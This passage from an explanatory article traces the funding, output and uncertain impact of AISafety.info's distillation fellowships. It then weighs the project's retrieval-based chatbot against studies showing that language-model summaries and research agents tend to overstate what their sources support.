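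Anyone who already follows AI can fill in the missing examples without noticing that they're missing. Most of the site's editors knew the subject, which may be why the passage was still there after two fellowships. Critics of the word "distillation" had complained about this kind of compression.

The team member who replied said that an overview for all audiences has to leave some claims unjustified, become too long, or cover less, but agreed that this section could use a bit more text and more links. The reader had also found it excessive that the site underlined a technical term and attached a pop-up definition every time the term appeared. The team member thought this complaint was reasonable too, but pointed out that if a term is defined only once, people who start halfway down the page may not realize there is a definition above.

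### The money and the third fellowship

The first funder, Rick Schwall of the group Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, approached the project and paid for the first fellowship. By autumn 2023, the team had received about $46,000 from that group and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, all of it for fellowships. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the fund's grant as $54,962 to Miles for "additional fellows". The fund approved it in March, around the time the first fellowship was due to begin.

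A full fellowship paid $7,500, so five fellows cost $37,500 for one term. The $46,000 grant would have covered that and left $8,500. The two grants together, about $100,000, would have paid for 13 full fellowships before prizes and other costs. That is consistent with two rounds of somewhat more than five fellows each, though some fellows may have been part-time.

The team also had an offer of $75,000 from Lightspeed Grants for another fellowship, exactly enough for two more terms with five fellows. This was a speculation grant, which Lightspeed Grants allowed some evaluators to give before the main round of decisions was over. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published Lightspeed's final results alongside its own. They included $99,000 for Stampy's AI Safety Info, with $75,000 of that in a first installment, and a separate $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info", with the purpose still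 to be announced.

The third fellowship had grant funding, and in October 2023 the team told readers to watch for an announcement "soon". The write-a-thon that month was partly a way to find people for it. But AISafety.info doesn't seem to have published dates or names for a third group, and it's unclear whether the fellowship ever ran. The team could have spent the grants on other work. On its undated donation page, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, the team asks for donations to "continue running distillation fellowships", but this doesn't show whether a third one took place.

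## What did the fellowship achieve, and can chatbots do the same work?

After two fellowships, AISafety.info had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. In October 2023, the team invited readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to look over the answers, calling this a soft launch. They planned a full launch, with a video for Rob Miles's large YouTube audience, once they were confident in the material.

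Volunteers had been writing answers for years, so the fellows wrote only some of the 280. The fellows listed 26 new answers in April 2023. At that rate, they would have written 156 in six months, a little over half the total, but this is only a guess and leaves out the time they spent improving old answers.

Answering a question about the team's funding application, Steven Kaas of AISafety.info said the site had had 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days. Kaas warned that this was a weak guide to the longer term, because the team had barely promoted the site yet. Elsewhere that year, the team reported about 20,000 visitors a month across the site's several addresses. Neither figure measures whether anyone understood what they read. The person who asked Kaas also wanted to know how long visitors stayed, and someone else asked how many went on to get involved in AI safety, but the team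 answered both with visitor numbers.

Olah and Carter's formula shows why the missing information matters. At the fellows' rate of pay, the roughly $100,000 in early grants would buy about 7,000 hours of work. If 15,000 people a month each saved five minutes by reading the site instead of something worse, they would together save 1,250 hours a month, and the time saved would match the time worked in under six months. If they each saved one minute, it would take more than two years. If most of them glanced at the front page and left, the time saved might never match the time worked.

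Readers' comments are also inconclusive. One reader of *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 2*, AISafety.info's April update, thought the answers would be a great resource for beginners and wanted them as a newsletter. At the soft launch, the team asked readers above all to report factual and logical mistakes. Readers complained about unexplained claims and confusing navigation. Nobody in the LessWrong comments reported a factual or logical mistake, though readers could also have done so in the answers' Google documents.

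In the funding application, the team said the site might not attract enough interest to justify its cost, for example if the answers never became good enough for a full launch. The team also feared that the site might mislead people. Visitor numbers help assess the first risk, but assessing the second would require asking readers what they had come to believe and what they did as a result.

### What happened to the fellows

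AISafety.info doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of either fellowship. At least one former fellow kept distilling. Markov, who wrote explanations of dozens of concepts for the site and helped build its chatbot, became the main author of the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook of more than 600 pages. The textbook's 2025 funding application repeats much of the argument of "Research Debt". According to the application, over 400 students used the book within six months, most of them on courses whose organizers had chosen it.

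The Atlas team also collects ratings from readers, including how well they think they understood each chapter. Newer chapters average 4.2 out of 5, against 3.7 for older ones. These ratings are more informative than a visitor count, though Wentworth had warned that readers can think they have understood when they haven't. It's also unclear how much credit the fellowship deserves, since Markov had other experience, including writing scripts for AI safety videos, and might have written a textbook anyway.

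Larger programs have the same difficulty. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them, not including AISafety.info's fellowship. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. At MATS, the researcher training program formerly called SERI MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this motivated might well have entered the field without help, so a program can look effective just because it selects them.

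Thomas-Walters suggested comparing the people who barely got into a program with those who barely missed out, since the two groups should be about equally able. Researchers could check public profiles 18 months later to see who was working full-time on AI safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the program mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, rather than recruit people who would never have entered it. Thomas-Walters replied that the time to a first job would be even easier to compare. Another commenter pointed out that organizers may run a program mostly for its three best participants, and a comparison near the cutoff would miss them.

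AISafety.info had about five fellows per round, far too few for this method unless it pooled its results with other programs. The answers the fellowship produced are much easier to test. For example, half of a group of newcomers could read the site's answer about shard theory, while the other half read one of the forum posts it draws on. Both halves would then apply the theory to a case they hadn't seen. The team planned to show visitors different versions of the site to find out which was easier to understand, but they don't seem to have published any results.

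### The automated distiller

The team wanted human writers to answer the most common questions and a chatbot, which they called an "automated distiller", to answer the "long tail" of uncommon ones. This fits Olah and Carter's formula, since having a chatbot write an explanation for a single reader takes little effort.

When the AISafety.info team announced a prototype chatbot, they explained how it answers questions. They first collected books, papers and blog posts about alignment. Software divides these texts into passages of a fixed length, and an OpenAI model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and a language model summarizes them, following instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources.

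The software adds one-sentence definitions of common jargon, written in advance by contributors, and recommends human-written answers as follow-up reading. Users could also choose one of three difficulty levels, which changed the model's instructions but not the passages it received.

In the prototype, the language model always wrote the first answer. AISafety.info's undated help page describes a setup closer to the original plan, in which the chatbot shows a human-written answer if there is one and otherwise generates its own.

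If someone asks whether shard theory would apply to an AI trained only on video games, the software might find one passage that defines the theory and another about game-playing systems. The model could combine them into a sensible answer or draw a conclusion that neither author would accept. Users can check the answer by following the links, but each user has to do this separately, whereas an editor checks a published answer once for everybody. Some of the interpretive labor therefore returns to the reader, who may be a beginner without the background to do it well.

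### How good are machine explanations?

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary might extend a result about certain patients to patients in general, change a finding from the past to the present tense, or turn it into a recommendation. One study found that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A model's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease.

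Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reviews new research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion in their summaries of abstracts roughly doubled.

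These results don't apply directly to the fellowship. Summaries by the three Claude models in the study didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee left them out of the comparison with human writers. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, unlike most of the people writing for AISafety.info. The measure is also strict for an explainer, because it counts a general statement in the present tense as a broadening even when the evidence supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements can make science easier to follow.

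The models in that study are now old, but people still do better than newer ones in tests. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary preferred the human one in 66 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. They also found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, by up to half a point on a five-point scale, though GPT and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence. A reader who judges an explanation by how smoothly it reads could therefore prefer the less informative one.

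Two of the study's other findings concern work closer to what distillers do. Human writers reorganized the source more than the models did, which is a step toward the rebuilding of ideas that Olah and Carter described, though still far from it. The human writers also added more useful background. On science articles, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, human summaries looked less accurate than the models' when Liu and colleagues checked them only against the source. Their measured accuracy recovered when the checks included outside knowledge, because much of what the writers had added was true.

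AISafety.info's chatbot combines passages from several texts, which is harder than summarizing one. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied seven AI systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. They looked for conclusions that were stronger than the cited documents as a whole justified, even if some of the evidence supported them. About 25 to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were misleading in this way, as were 45 to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85 to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. One common mistake was to combine separate findings into a claim that nobody had tested, as in the video game example. The problem was worse when the question asked for an overview of a topic, as many of AISafety.info's questions do.

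The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the scoring, and a human annotator who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of the model's serious criticisms. There were also no human-written reports for comparison, so we don't know how often a distillation fellow would have made the same mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing the documents or the instruction alone reduced it much less. The prototype at AISafety.info gave its model selected passages, so the model could easily miss a qualification a few paragraphs later.

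On this evidence, a chatbot is a reasonable choice for a question that no person would have time to answer. It can also answer follow-up questions. The newcomer who read on the site that AI systems were "increasingly capable" and wondered "capable of what?" could have asked a chatbot right away. There is still a good case for a human editor on common questions, because one careful correction helps thousands of readers. But none of these three studies tested whether readers learned more from people or from machines, and nobody seems to have compared the chatbot's answers with the fellows'.

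Some distillers now use AI tools in their work. The Atlas team uses them to analyze hundreds of sources at once for its newest material. Even so, the team estimated in 2025 that bringing one section of an older chapter up to standard would take at least 20 hours.

Topos Institute's proposal for reusable explanations would make human work cheaper without relying on chatbots. Its author, Hamidah Oderinwale, also wants readers to help edit explanations, and wants the people who write them to get academic credit. Projects would measure how much readers' comprehension improved, which could help persuade funders to pay.

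AISafety.info already let anyone comment on its answers and planned to let other websites embed its search function, but it didn't publish that kind of data. Oderinwale also concedes that inviting contributions doesn't guarantee them. Most papers on alphaXiv, a site built for discussing research papers, have no comments.

### The project since the fellowships

The AISafety.info team wrote in *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal for $40,000, that "Stampy is about to die". They had cut spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and were working with a skeleton crew. The appeal had raised $375 by February 2026 and $395 by May, enough for about two days at the reduced rate.

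The team may have had other income. At $12,000 a month, the $99,000 in Lightspeed's 2023 results would have lasted about eight months, so someone probably supported the project after that. But no later grant seems to be on public record.

The team had committed to finishing a video with Miles and to finishing an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about extinction from advanced AI. With more money, they hoped to make more videos, translate articles, run outreach events and write more answers. Unlike AISafety.info's general donation page, the appeal didn't mention further fellowships.

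AISafety.info had not stopped publishing entirely. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new writing on AI safety, includes an answer from the site titled "What is a representation theorem?", dated 26 February 2026. The answer explains when someone's preferences between uncertain outcomes can be described as maximizing expected utility. This is a fairly specialized question, of the kind the team had once planned to leave to the chatbot.
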